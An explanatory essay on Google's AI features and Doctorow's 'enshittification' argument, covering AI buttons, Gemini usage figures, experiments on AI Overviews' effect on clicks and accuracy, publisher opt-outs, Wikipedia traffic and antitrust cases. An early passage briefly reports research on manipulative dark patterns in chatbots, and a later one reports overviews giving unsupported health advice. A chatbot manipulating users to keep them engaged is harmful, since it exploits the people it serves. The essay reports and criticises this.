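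Beignon and colleagues also studied the language and images used to present these features. Companies marked them with sparkles and described them as magic, or gave them names such as Copilot and Companion. The researchers argue that this discourages people from asking what a feature does or how well it works. Users who think of a feature as magic try something else when it fails, and those who think of it as an assistant may assume their instructions were unclear.

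The collection shows that these tactics exist in widely used software, but not how common they are. The researchers found many examples in apps they used themselves, and others through friends, social media and public appeals. They give no counts because they did not set out to collect a representative sample. They had no comparison group of new features without AI, which companies may promote in much the same way, and they did not measure how often people opened an AI by mistake. They say they are not claiming that the designs are deliberately harmful, and that most are not deceptive in the usual sense, because people can see that they are using AI. Their main objection is environmental, because AI consumes electricity even when people use it without wanting to.

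Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that influence is increasingly built into less visible places, namely default settings, automatic suggestions and the conversation itself, where people get used to it. The design of the conversation affects how long people stay, which is the other thing Doctorow thinks companies measure. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a list of 37 dark patterns that researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, compiled after examining ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several companion chatbots.

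Offering people AI help they didn't ask for may also make them less willing to use AI. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants responded to descriptions of imagined situations. When the AI offered help before anyone had asked, people felt a greater threat to their sense of self. That made them less willing to accept the help, less likely to expect to use AI in future, and less confident that AI tools would be useful. People may respond differently to a real button than to an imagined situation. But if the effect holds, a company that wanted loyal users would do better to wait until they asked for help. A company that interrupts them may need high usage figures this quarter, or it may have misjudged what people like.

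### A billion monthly users

The obvious reply to Doctorow is that many people use these products. 9to5Google reported that Gemini had 90 million monthly users in October 2024 and 650 million a year later. In August 2026, Google announced in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that the app had passed a billion monthly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, repeated the claim with its quarterly results on 28 October. Rijo notes in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that the results included no figures for daily use, paying AI subscribers or revenue from the app.

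A monthly user count includes people who use a product only once. Suppose that of 100 phone owners, 20 use an AI assistant every day, 30 open it by mistake once a month, and 50 never open it. The monthly count is 50, but only 21 people open it on an average day. If a company published both its monthly and daily counts, outsiders would have some idea of how many users were regulars.

It is also unclear which uses Google counts. 9to5Google inferred in 2025 that the figure covered only the separate Gemini app, on phones and the web. Gulf News' *User surge comes as Google reshapes AI unit* says Google based the 2026 figure on how many people use the app "across its ecosystem". If Google counts only the separate app, a mistaken tap in Gmail or Google Docs does not add to the billion. That would weaken Doctorow's explanation for those buttons, unless Google measures their use in another way. A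 gesture or power button that opens the app could still add to the count.

Plenty of Gemini use is clearly deliberate. Google credited an image-making tool with attracting 23 million new users in September 2025. It says 63% of users talk to Gemini, though some of them may just be asking a phone's built-in assistant to set a timer. Rijo also cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes, but prompts are a better measure of demand than user counts because people seldom write one by accident. In October Google limited free accounts to its lightest model, which makes sense if it thinks enough people will pay for the better ones.

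The technology writer Anil Dash has pointed out that people choose to download AI apps. Misplaced buttons do not easily explain ChatGPT's popularity, since so many of its users went looking for it. But people can want an AI app without wanting AI in their email program. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) reports on a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, while most thought that avoiding it had become difficult or impossible.

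Schools had a particularly hard time refusing. In *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, written for EFF, Mir (2026) says Google activated Gemini in August 2026 for 150 million schoolchildren who use Google Classroom. Google later gave administrators a new way to turn the AI off, but it would have turned off Google Search as well. After complaints, Google separated the two and made the AI services off by default. Schools were locked in because they cannot easily replace the software that all their classes use, and Google had tied the AI to something they needed. Google's quick retreat suggests that public anger can restrain a company even when its customers have trouble leaving.

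Investors were not satisfied with a billion users either. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% the day after the October results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). Advertising revenue was lower than analysts had expected, and the company had spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in a quarter when its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, attributes the fall to worries about AI spending. Investors already knew about the billion users, so the fall doesn't show that user numbers never help a share price. It does suggest that they cannot make up for disappointing finances, which leaves less reason to chase accidental taps than Doctorow supposes. Paying customers are more persuasive to investors, and Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud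 revenue doubles to $31 billion*, describes strong growth in the division that sells computing and AI to other businesses.

### Reverse centaurs

Doctorow has since shifted his emphasis towards those businesses and their workers. His book on AI, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out in June 2026. He uses "centaur" for a person who gets help from a machine, such as a writer with a spellchecker, and "reverse centaur" for a person who has to serve as the machine's assistant. One of his examples of a reverse centaur is a radiologist who must approve an AI's readings of scans faster than anyone could properly check them, and who takes the blame when it misses a tumour.

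The growth-stock argument still applies, but the pitch to investors is now about cutting employers' wage costs. An AI company might persuade a hospital to dismiss radiologists who cost $20 million a year and spend $10 million on its software instead. If investors expect many employers to do the same, the AI company's shares become very valuable, even when few people use an AI button in Gmail. Doctorow thinks such sales depend more on convincing the employer than on whether the AI can do the job.

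The Norwegian Consumer Council gives an example that fits Doctorow's argument. The payments company Klarna claimed to have replaced 700 customer service agents with AI, then changed course after support quality and customer satisfaction fell. But this part of his argument gets weaker as AI improves. If the software reads scans as well as the radiologists it replaces, they still lose their jobs, but patients do not get a worse service.

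## AI Overviews and the people who search

An AI Overview is a summary that Google shows on some search results pages, usually above everything else. It appears whether or not the user wants it, unlike Google's AI buttons, which do nothing until someone presses them. A version of Google's Gemini model writes the summary from web pages that Google's search system finds, and the summary links to some of them. On a computer, up to three sources appear beside the text, while a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

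Google began testing the summaries in May 2023 and launched them across the United States a year later. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the summaries spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of monthly users at 2.5 billion.

How often people see an overview depends heavily on what they type. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Half of these searches were about sport, and three-quarters were no more than three words long. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 84.3% of questions beginning with "how". Agnoli and colleagues entered much longer questions about health in September and got an overview for 96.4% of them.

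AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation in which the user can ask follow-up questions. In October 2024 Google also began placing advertisements inside some overviews for American phone users. Xu and colleagues found none inside the 7,583 overviews they collected, and only 2.2% of the results pages with those overviews had an advertisement anywhere. But just 158 of their searches were about shopping, where advertisements are most common.

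### The dispute about 2019

People were complaining that Google Search was getting worse before it had AI summaries. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *It's Not Just You*, Doctorow says that in 2019 Prabhakar Raghavan, who was in charge of search revenue, suggested removing aids such as spelling correction and automatic synonyms. People would then have to search two or three times to find what they wanted, and Google could show them ads each time. Ben Gomes, who ran the technical side of search, thought this was a terrible idea, but by Doctorow's account he lost the argument.

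Doctorow relies on emails from the US government's antitrust case against Google and on the technology writer Ed Zitron's reading of them. Gizmodo reported that government lawyers showed the court emails from 2019 between Gomes and his colleagues. Google says people choose its search engine because it is better than others, and denies that its advertising business affects the unpaid results. Pixel Envy's *The Utility of Google Search Was Sacrificed for Ad Growth* warns that Zitron used only a sample of the emails, so his account is incomplete and may be wrong.

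The emails are good evidence that Google's executives disagreed about how hard to push for growth. They are weaker evidence that Google deliberately made its results worse, since companies don't carry out every idea proposed in an email. Outsiders don't have to rely on emails to judge AI Overviews, because two researchers have tested what happens when the overviews disappear.

### An experiment with hidden overviews

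For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The experiment ran from 7 January to 10 February 2026, and each of the 1,065 participants took part for two weeks.

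The extension randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google search (36% chance, 396 people), Google search with the overviews hidden (36% chance, 374 people), or Google's AI Mode for every search (28% chance, 295 people). When it hid an overview, the extension moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both the ordinary and hidden-overview groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

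Random assignment matters because overviews tend to appear on particular kinds of search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that in March 2025 the odds of clicking on a result were roughly half as high when an overview appeared. But people may click less on those searches anyway, for example because they want a single fact. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by comparing searches that would all have shown an overview if the extension had not interfered.

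Google produced an overview, or would have, on about 42% of searches. The table shows what people did on those searches. An organic click is a click on an unpaid result, and a zero-click search here is one with no organic click.

| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

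The other 58% of searches had no overview for the extension to hide, and on these the two groups made about the same number of organic clicks (0.63 and 0.66 per search). We would expect this if the overviews caused the difference on the searches that had them.

The loss of 0.23 clicks per search applies to 42% of searches, so overviews removed roughly 10 organic clicks from every 100 searches (0.42 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10). Across all searches, the group shown overviews averaged 0.52 clicks per search and the other group averaged 0.64, a difference of 12 clicks per 100 searches. This figure is slightly higher because it includes the small difference on searches without an overview, which was probably due to chance.

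Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land reported the new figures. Overviews appeared on 41% of searches. Those searches led to 0.37 organic clicks each when people could see the Overview and 0.62 when they could not. The loss across all searches is still about 10 clicks per 100. Sen told Seufert, who interviewed both researchers for *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that they had swapped the two groups after the first two weeks and got consistent results.

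Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Hiding one of these raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one further down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google decides where each overview goes, so searches with lower overviews may differ in other ways too. But the result suggests that Google could keep the feature and take far fewer clicks from websites by moving it down the page, or by letting people open it when they want it.

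### What unchanged satisfaction can show

At the end of the two weeks, participants gave Google average ratings of about 4 on a five-point scale for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, whether or not they had seen overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from other websites without measurably improving search. But the result also counts against the claim that overviews have made search worse, because participants were no more satisfied without them.

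The participants did get something from the overviews, or they would have kept clicking. Hiding them added 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools, but only 0.15 among everyone else, which suggests that some people chose to rely on the summary. Agarwal told Seufert that people seem to take their answer from whatever is at the top of the page, and that they are equally happy to visit a few links when there is no overview.

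Agarwal also acknowledged that the survey could have missed a small improvement, because people answered it after two weeks rather than while searching. The average participant made about 98 searches and would have seen about 41 overviews. If each overview saved ten seconds, the total saving would be less than seven minutes. That is a real benefit, but few people would remember it when asked to rate Google out of five.

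The survey could detect larger changes. According to PPC Land, people in the AI Mode group scored Google 1.14 points lower for satisfaction and 0.87 points lower for ease of finding information. Many others in this group had already dropped out, and they probably liked AI Mode even less. But the extension sent these people to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, so their scores are weak evidence of what people think when they choose AI Mode for questions that suit it.

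Google has argued that people who click after seeing an overview make "higher-quality clicks". If overviews mainly saved people from useless pages, the extra visits by the group whose overviews were hidden should have been shorter. PPC Land reports that this group spent about as long on the sites it visited and was no more likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds. Any time the overviews saved therefore did not come mainly from sparing people bad websites.

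The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were people who agreed to let researchers record their browsing for pay. On a phone, an overview can fill most of the screen, so it may be more useful and harder to ignore. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people learn to skip the summaries or lose the habit of checking them. Satisfaction ratings also don't reflect mistakes that nobody noticed.

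### Clicks on advertisements

On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on about two advertisements per 100 searches, whether or not they saw the overview. If Google designed the overviews to push people towards advertisements, those who saw them should have clicked on more. Advertisements received a larger share of their clicks, roughly 5% instead of 3%, but only because organic clicks fell.

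This is some evidence against the idea that overviews are a way to make searchers more profitable, but Agarwal and Sen warn that their estimate is imprecise. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), which they registered before the experiment began, they planned for about 1,500 participants, and they ended up with 1,065. The experiment would probably miss a rise of a tenth in clicks on advertisements, for example from 20 to 22 per 1,000 searches, though a rise that size would be worth a great deal to Google. The estimate also leaves out the price advertisers paid for each click and any advertisements inside overviews on phones.

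The experiment gives little support to a charge of enshittification in the strict sense, since it found no sign that advertisers had gained or that searchers felt worse off. Google looks more like a company defending itself against ChatGPT. Seufert says people at Google told him they knew websites would lose traffic, but asked what else they could have done when chatbots threatened their business.

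### How often the overviews are wrong

Google says AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate", or make things up, in the way that other AI products do. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested the overviews with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

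*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested the overviews. Its software collected each overview and the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the overview gave the right answer, and Oumi's own AI model checked whether the passages supported each claim. Staff checked a small sample of these judgments by hand. In the February test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and a third of all claims had no support in the cited passages.

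On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both tests, the share of correct answers rose from 89% in the older overviews to 94% in the newer ones. But the share of answers that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, which made the newer overviews harder for readers to check.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that people do not search for questions like these and that some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about typical searches. The Decoder extrapolates from the 9% error rate to millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that Google does as badly on everyday searches as on hard trivia.

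Xu and colleagues used popular searches, so a great many were about sport. They broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 judgments they checked. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. No page mentioned 7% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

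The share of unsupported claims may be overstated, because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from the videos and social media posts that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5%. The test measures only whether an overview agrees with its sources, so a claim copied accurately from a mistaken page would pass.

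Mistakes matter more when people ask about their health. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical questions. GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The accuracy score makes them look less accurate than they were, because 89% of the lost points were for leaving something out. On questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

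For 2,065 questions, physicians had listed specific false or harmful statements to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the overviews included at least one of the listed statements. Among the overviews that had passed a broader test for factual errors, 28% still contained at least one.

Agnoli and colleagues also estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements the researchers could check. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of its sources recommended. The study's questions were longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, but the main results were similar for the shorter ones alone.

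The three studies found that 11% of claims were unsupported for popular searches, about 33% for hard trivia and about 43% for health. The questions explain some of the difference, but the methods also differed. Oumi compared claims only with the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Oumi's checker and corrected their estimate because the checker was stricter than human reviewers. Without a common method, we can't say how much riskier an overview about health is.

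None of the studies shows that searchers are worse informed than before. People who click on links can also land on a bad page or misread a good one, and the researchers didn't measure what searchers would have believed if they had clicked through instead. The sources haven't clearly got worse either. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited slightly less credible pages than the top five ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews' sources were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three.

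People are now less likely to notice a mistake, because searchers who see an overview visit fewer websites. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. Citations don't guarantee accuracy either. In the health study, overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them, and answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate.

### Whether people search more

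Google has its own evidence that people like AI Overviews. At its developer conference in May 2025, it said they had increased searches by more than 10% in the United States and India for the kinds of queries that show them. It did not publish the data behind this figure.

The experiment is too small to show whether AI Overviews make people search more. People in the ordinary group made about 98 searches each, and those with hidden overviews made about five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If overviews increase the relevant searches by 10%, hiding them should reduce each person's total by about four searches in two weeks. The result is therefore consistent with both Google's claim and no effect.

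Even a real increase in searches would be hard to interpret. People may search more because Google now helps with questions they would not have asked before, or because the first answer was poor. In Doctorow's account of 2019, Google made its results worse in the hope of gaining extra searches. To distinguish the two explanations, Google would have to report how many of the extra searches were new questions and how many were second attempts.

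### How easily searchers could leave

Google often says that competition is only a click away. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, nearly all of whom used Google. They asked some participants which search engine they wanted and guided them through any change. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing, so very few people were staying with Google just because changing a setting was too much trouble.

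The researchers offered other participants money to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58% of Google users agreed. When the payments ended and the researchers asked those who had switched to choose again, 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. They could have switched at any time, but had not known that they might like Bing.

Allcott and colleagues also paid people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. After two months, 46% of those who had accepted were still using it. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten or not bothered to change back. The researchers estimate that 34% of users think so little about their choice of search engine that they keep whichever one they have.

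In the stay-or-leave condition, the switching cost S is close to zero, but leaving also depends on what people believe Bing is worth, and many underestimate it or never compare it with Google. This lock-in is much weaker than Facebook's. Most people would stay with Google even if they knew more. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing all these obstacles would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Making Bing the default in every browser would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many strongly prefer Google.

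Weak lock-in can still protect a company that lets quality fall. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use Bing, then reversed the order of its unpaid results for some of them. These people rated Bing's results as worse, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, and the true fall was probably no more than 9 points. The court in the antitrust case drew a similar conclusion from Google's own experiments, which suggested that Google could make search significantly worse without losing much revenue. This supports Doctorow's view that Google could afford to make search worse in 2019, though it is not evidence that Google did so.

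The study compared only Google and Bing, but people unhappy with search can now also ask a chatbot. They may also react more strongly to a visible change than to a gradual loss of quality. Agarwal and Sen's participants hardly noticed whether they had overviews. But when the extension sent every search to AI Mode, far more people uninstalled it, and some found and installed another extension that brought back the plain list of links.

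## AI Overviews and the publishers they draw on

Websites let Google copy and index their pages because Google sends them visitors, and neither side pays the other. Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket, describe this as a stable exchange that lasted about two decades. Google got pages for people to search, and publishers, meaning anyone who puts pages on the web, got readers who might look at advertisements, subscribe, or later return directly.

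An ordinary search result shows a title and a line or two of text, so a reader who wants more has to click. An AI Overview gives more on the results page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks on unpaid results by about 40%.

Evidence has often contradicted publishers' past complaints about Google. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites research on Google News, which shows headlines and links. When it became unavailable in Spain in 2014, Spanish publishers lost visitors because the links had been bringing them readers. Unlike a list of headlines, though, a complete answer may leave people with no reason to click.

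Publishers depend on Google far more than searchers do. A searcher can try Bing in a minute, but a publisher that leaves Google loses nearly everyone who would have found it there. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Billboard, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025), Penske said that Google includes publishers in its search results only if it can also use their articles in its AI summaries.

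### Keeping a page out of AI Overviews

Google uses web pages to train AI models and to ground their answers. Training adjusts a model in advance, using large amounts of text. Grounding happens when someone searches, with Google finding relevant pages and the model writing an answer from them. AI Overviews rely on grounding, so a publisher that refuses only training will still find its articles used in them.

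The bluntest way for a site to keep its text out of AI Overviews is to block Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google Search. A site does this in robots.txt, a file of instructions for such programs. Blocking Googlebot also keeps the text out of ordinary search. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI is built into Search, so the same crawler serves both. A noindex instruction removes a page from Google Search altogether.

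Sites can use another robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, to keep their pages from being used to train future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. The entry does not affect whether a page appears in AI Overviews.

Snippet controls limit the text that Google shows from a page. The strictest, nosnippet, keeps the page out of overviews but also removes the text under its title in ordinary results. GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews* warns that a bare title looks odd and will probably get fewer clicks. Publishers can instead cap the number of characters shown or hide particular passages. Until June 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of the overviews had to accept a worse listing in ordinary results or none at all.

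On 3 June 2026, Google began testing a better option, a switch in Search Console, the tool site owners use to manage how their pages appear in search. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that owners can include or exclude a site, or let part of it inherit the whole site's setting. Excluding a site removes its content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, usually within a day or two. Sites are included by default. In February, a Google executive had called this kind of control a huge engineering challenge.

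| Setting | AI Overviews | Ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google cannot read the page | Google cannot read the page |
| noindex | Page excluded | Page excluded |
| Google-Extended | Page can still appear | No change |
| nosnippet | Page excluded | Title without any text |
| Search Console switch | Site excluded | No change in ranking, according to Google |

The switch is therefore the only setting that takes a site out of the overviews and leaves its ordinary listing intact. It cannot yet exclude individual pages. It also does not stop training, so a publisher that objects to both the overviews and training also needs Google-Extended. Google first offered the switch to some site owners in the UK and promised a global release after testing. Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls rolling out beyond the UK* reports that owners in the United States and elsewhere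 have since seen it.

### Refusing alone

Opting out does not remove the overview from the results page, because Google can write one from other sites. Suppose a publisher would get 100 visits from a set of searches without overviews. At roughly the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, it would get 60 with overviews, including about 5 through links inside them. If it opted out alone, it would lose those 5 and get 55. If every site with a good answer opted out, Google would have nothing to summarise and the publisher would get 100 again. Publishers face the same difficulty as Facebook users who want to leave, because they would all gain by opting out together but the first to do so would lose visits.

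Five visits out of 60 is a small loss, and speakers at a publishers' conference in London urged publishers to try the opt-out switch. But Tobitt (2026) notes in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google has reportedly threatened to withhold its trial deals to pay for content from those who opt out. Their news sites may also disappear from the Top Stories boxes that Google now places inside some overviews, according to one analyst in Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now*, though Google has not confirmed this.

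Publishers also have difficulty working out what they would lose. Google added reports on AI features to Search Console in June. According to PPC Land, they contain impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates. A publisher can learn that overviews showed a page 10,000 times, but not how many people then visited it.

### Search visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes detailed traffic records, so outsiders can look for the effect of AI Overviews on a real site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, used 13 months of data beginning in December 2023. They compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and then with visits to the French versions. Google made overviews a standard part of American search in May 2024, so English articles were affected first. If people had lost interest in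 a subject, both versions should have lost readers.

The method is called difference-in-differences, and in its simplest form the effect is

(English after ÷ English before) ÷ (German after ÷ German before) − 1

If visits to English Wikipedia fell from 100 to 90 and visits to German Wikipedia fell from 50 to 47.5, the effect would be 0.90 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or about −5.3%. The actual estimates were −5.45% relative to German and −4.82% relative to French, which the researchers convert into about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month. Overviews cite Wikipedia more often than almost any other site, but those links did not make up for the loss.

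A fall of 5% can be consistent with the 40% in the experiment, because most visits to English Wikipedia did not involve an overview. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of its search visitors were American, 30% of their searches produced an overview, and overviews cut clicks from those searches by 40%, the total would fall by 4.8% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4).

The main weakness is that the data do not show which country a reader is in, so the study uses language as a substitute. Anything else that affected English readers more than German or French ones after May 2024, such as faster adoption of ChatGPT, would produce the same pattern. The researchers found no sign of a decline just before the launch, but they had only five months of earlier data. Their tests showed that the result would hold if unrelated drift were up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, and 35% for French,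 which is not a wide margin.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Search visits to English articles fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese articles over a shorter period. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, counted all page views and found a fall of about 15% relative to four other languages. It also found larger losses for articles on culture than for articles on science and technology. All these comparisons point to a loss, but we can't be confident that it was 5% rather than 15%.

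### Lost income

Wikipedia does not sell advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a commercial publisher that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would lose between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year in advertising revenue. That is modest for one of the world's most visited websites, but a much smaller loss can put a small publisher out of business.

Most evidence of actual losses comes from the publishers themselves. eMarketer's *Google faces first major publisher lawsuit over AI Overviews* reports Penske's claim that its affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when readers buy products it links to, had fallen by more than a third from its peak by late 2024. Penske blames overviews, but by the end of that year they had been available to all American users for only about seven months. PPC Land mentions a guide for foreigners in Berlin whose founder says overviews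 cut its traffic by 70%. Publishers whose traffic collapsed are more likely to speak up than those whose traffic held steady, so we can't infer from these cases what happened to a typical publisher.

Many publishers were already struggling before AI Overviews. One of the local newspaper owners who sued Google told the Courier-Herald (*Publishers lose Google case, for now*) that he runs three papers with two part-time staff and some freelancers, and has two other jobs. If those papers closed, it would be hard to say how much AI Overviews had contributed.

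### Google's argument about better clicks

Google replies that the visitors who still come are worth more. It says people who click from a page with an overview are likely to spend longer on the site they visit. Liz Reid, a Google vice president responsible for search, has also said they are more likely to buy something.

Google could be right about the average visit even if publishers lose out. Suppose ten people visit a site, six for three minutes each and four for ten seconds each. If an overview gives those four what they wanted and they no longer visit, the average visit rises from under two minutes to three, but the site has four fewer visitors and the other six stay no longer than before.

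Agarwal and Sen did not find even this improvement. By the measures PPC Land reports, such as time on site and how often people left at once, visitors were about equally engaged whether or not they had seen overviews. Clicks fell from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, so each remaining click would have to be worth 68% more for publishers to break even.

Time on a page is difficult to record accurately, and none of these measures shows whether a visitor bought something or subscribed. In the experiment, the clear losses came from searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers could not detect an effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, though they had fewer of these. Sites that mainly answer questions may therefore lose a great deal, while shops lose little.

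A Google spokesperson also told Columbia Journalism Review that the company sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day. This does not rule out a large fall in traffic, because Google did not say how many clicks it used to send.

### How closely this fits the third stage

Publishers' experience with Google resembles Doctorow's account of Facebook. Google sent them readers for free for years, but now it shows more of their writing and sends them fewer readers. Until 2026, they could not keep their work out of AI Overviews without harming their position in search, and most still supply their pages.

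Google's gain is less obvious, because clicks on advertisements did not rise in the experiment. But Google gets free content that some of its competitors pay for. In its lawsuit, Penske named OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that buy content, and argued that Google's free supply puts rivals at a disadvantage. Overviews may also keep people from moving to ChatGPT, which would protect Google's advertising income without increasing it.

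AI Overviews do not fully fit the third stage of enshittification. In that stage users lose as well, but searchers in the experiment were no less satisfied with overviews than without them. Google's paying customers are advertisers, not publishers, and there is little sign that overviews have given advertisers a worse deal. Google has used its power over publishers to offer searchers something they may find convenient, which is unfair to publishers if they have no real choice. Overviews would fit the third stage fully if Google later made the answers worse for searchers too, for example by filling them with advertisements.

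### Regulators and courts

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has done the most to change publishers' position. It has given Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company that are proportionate to aims such as fair dealing. The CMA imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026, the day Google announced its switch.

According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from training and from grounding, both in search and in products such as the Gemini app. It may not rank them lower for doing so. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how many clicks they get from AI features, which would fill the gap in its current reports. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and another three months to provide a control for individual pages.

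The CMA expects this to help publishers negotiate payment, but a publisher that can only refuse on its own has little bargaining power. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (January 2026), the regulator said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to do more about fair terms for content. It has since said it could act sooner. Agarwal and Sen point out that neither an opt-out nor payment brings back lost visitors, and suggest making the links to sources much more prominent.

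The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), it is examining whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and whether privileged access to their content disadvantages rival AI developers. It is also looking at Google's use of YouTube videos. The investigation has no legal deadline and appears to be still open.

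American publishers have so far lost in court. Amit Mehta, the federal judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, has dismissed three of their cases. In March 2026 he dismissed a suit by the owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that Mehta found the owners lacked standing and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news.

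Penske and the education company Chegg argued, under a theory called reciprocal dealing, that Google was using its power in search to make publishers hand over content for AI in return for a place in the results. At a hearing in August 2026, Google's lawyers called overviews a "product improvement" and described the old exchange of pages for visitors as a "vague historical course of dealing". Mehta replied that the situation "all seems really unfair", according to posts by Jason Kint quoted in Search Engine Journal. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, so he had an interest in the outcome.

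Mehta nevertheless dismissed both suits on 30 September. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, quotes the judge's conclusion that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". But Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, emphasises the gap between concerns about monopoly power and what federal law covers. This supports Doctorow's argument that American antitrust law no longer does much to restrain dominant companies. Copyright may offer publishers another route, because courts can consider whether a new use of a work replaces the original. Agarwal and Sen's results are relevant to that question.

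### If there is less to summarise

Publishers most fear that AI Overviews will undermine the sites the summaries draw on. With fewer visitors, a site earns less and publishes less, so Google has less to summarise and its answers get worse. Unpaid writers may lose interest too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that Wikipedia's contributors respond to the size of their audience. They describe this cycle of decline as a possibility but did not measure it.

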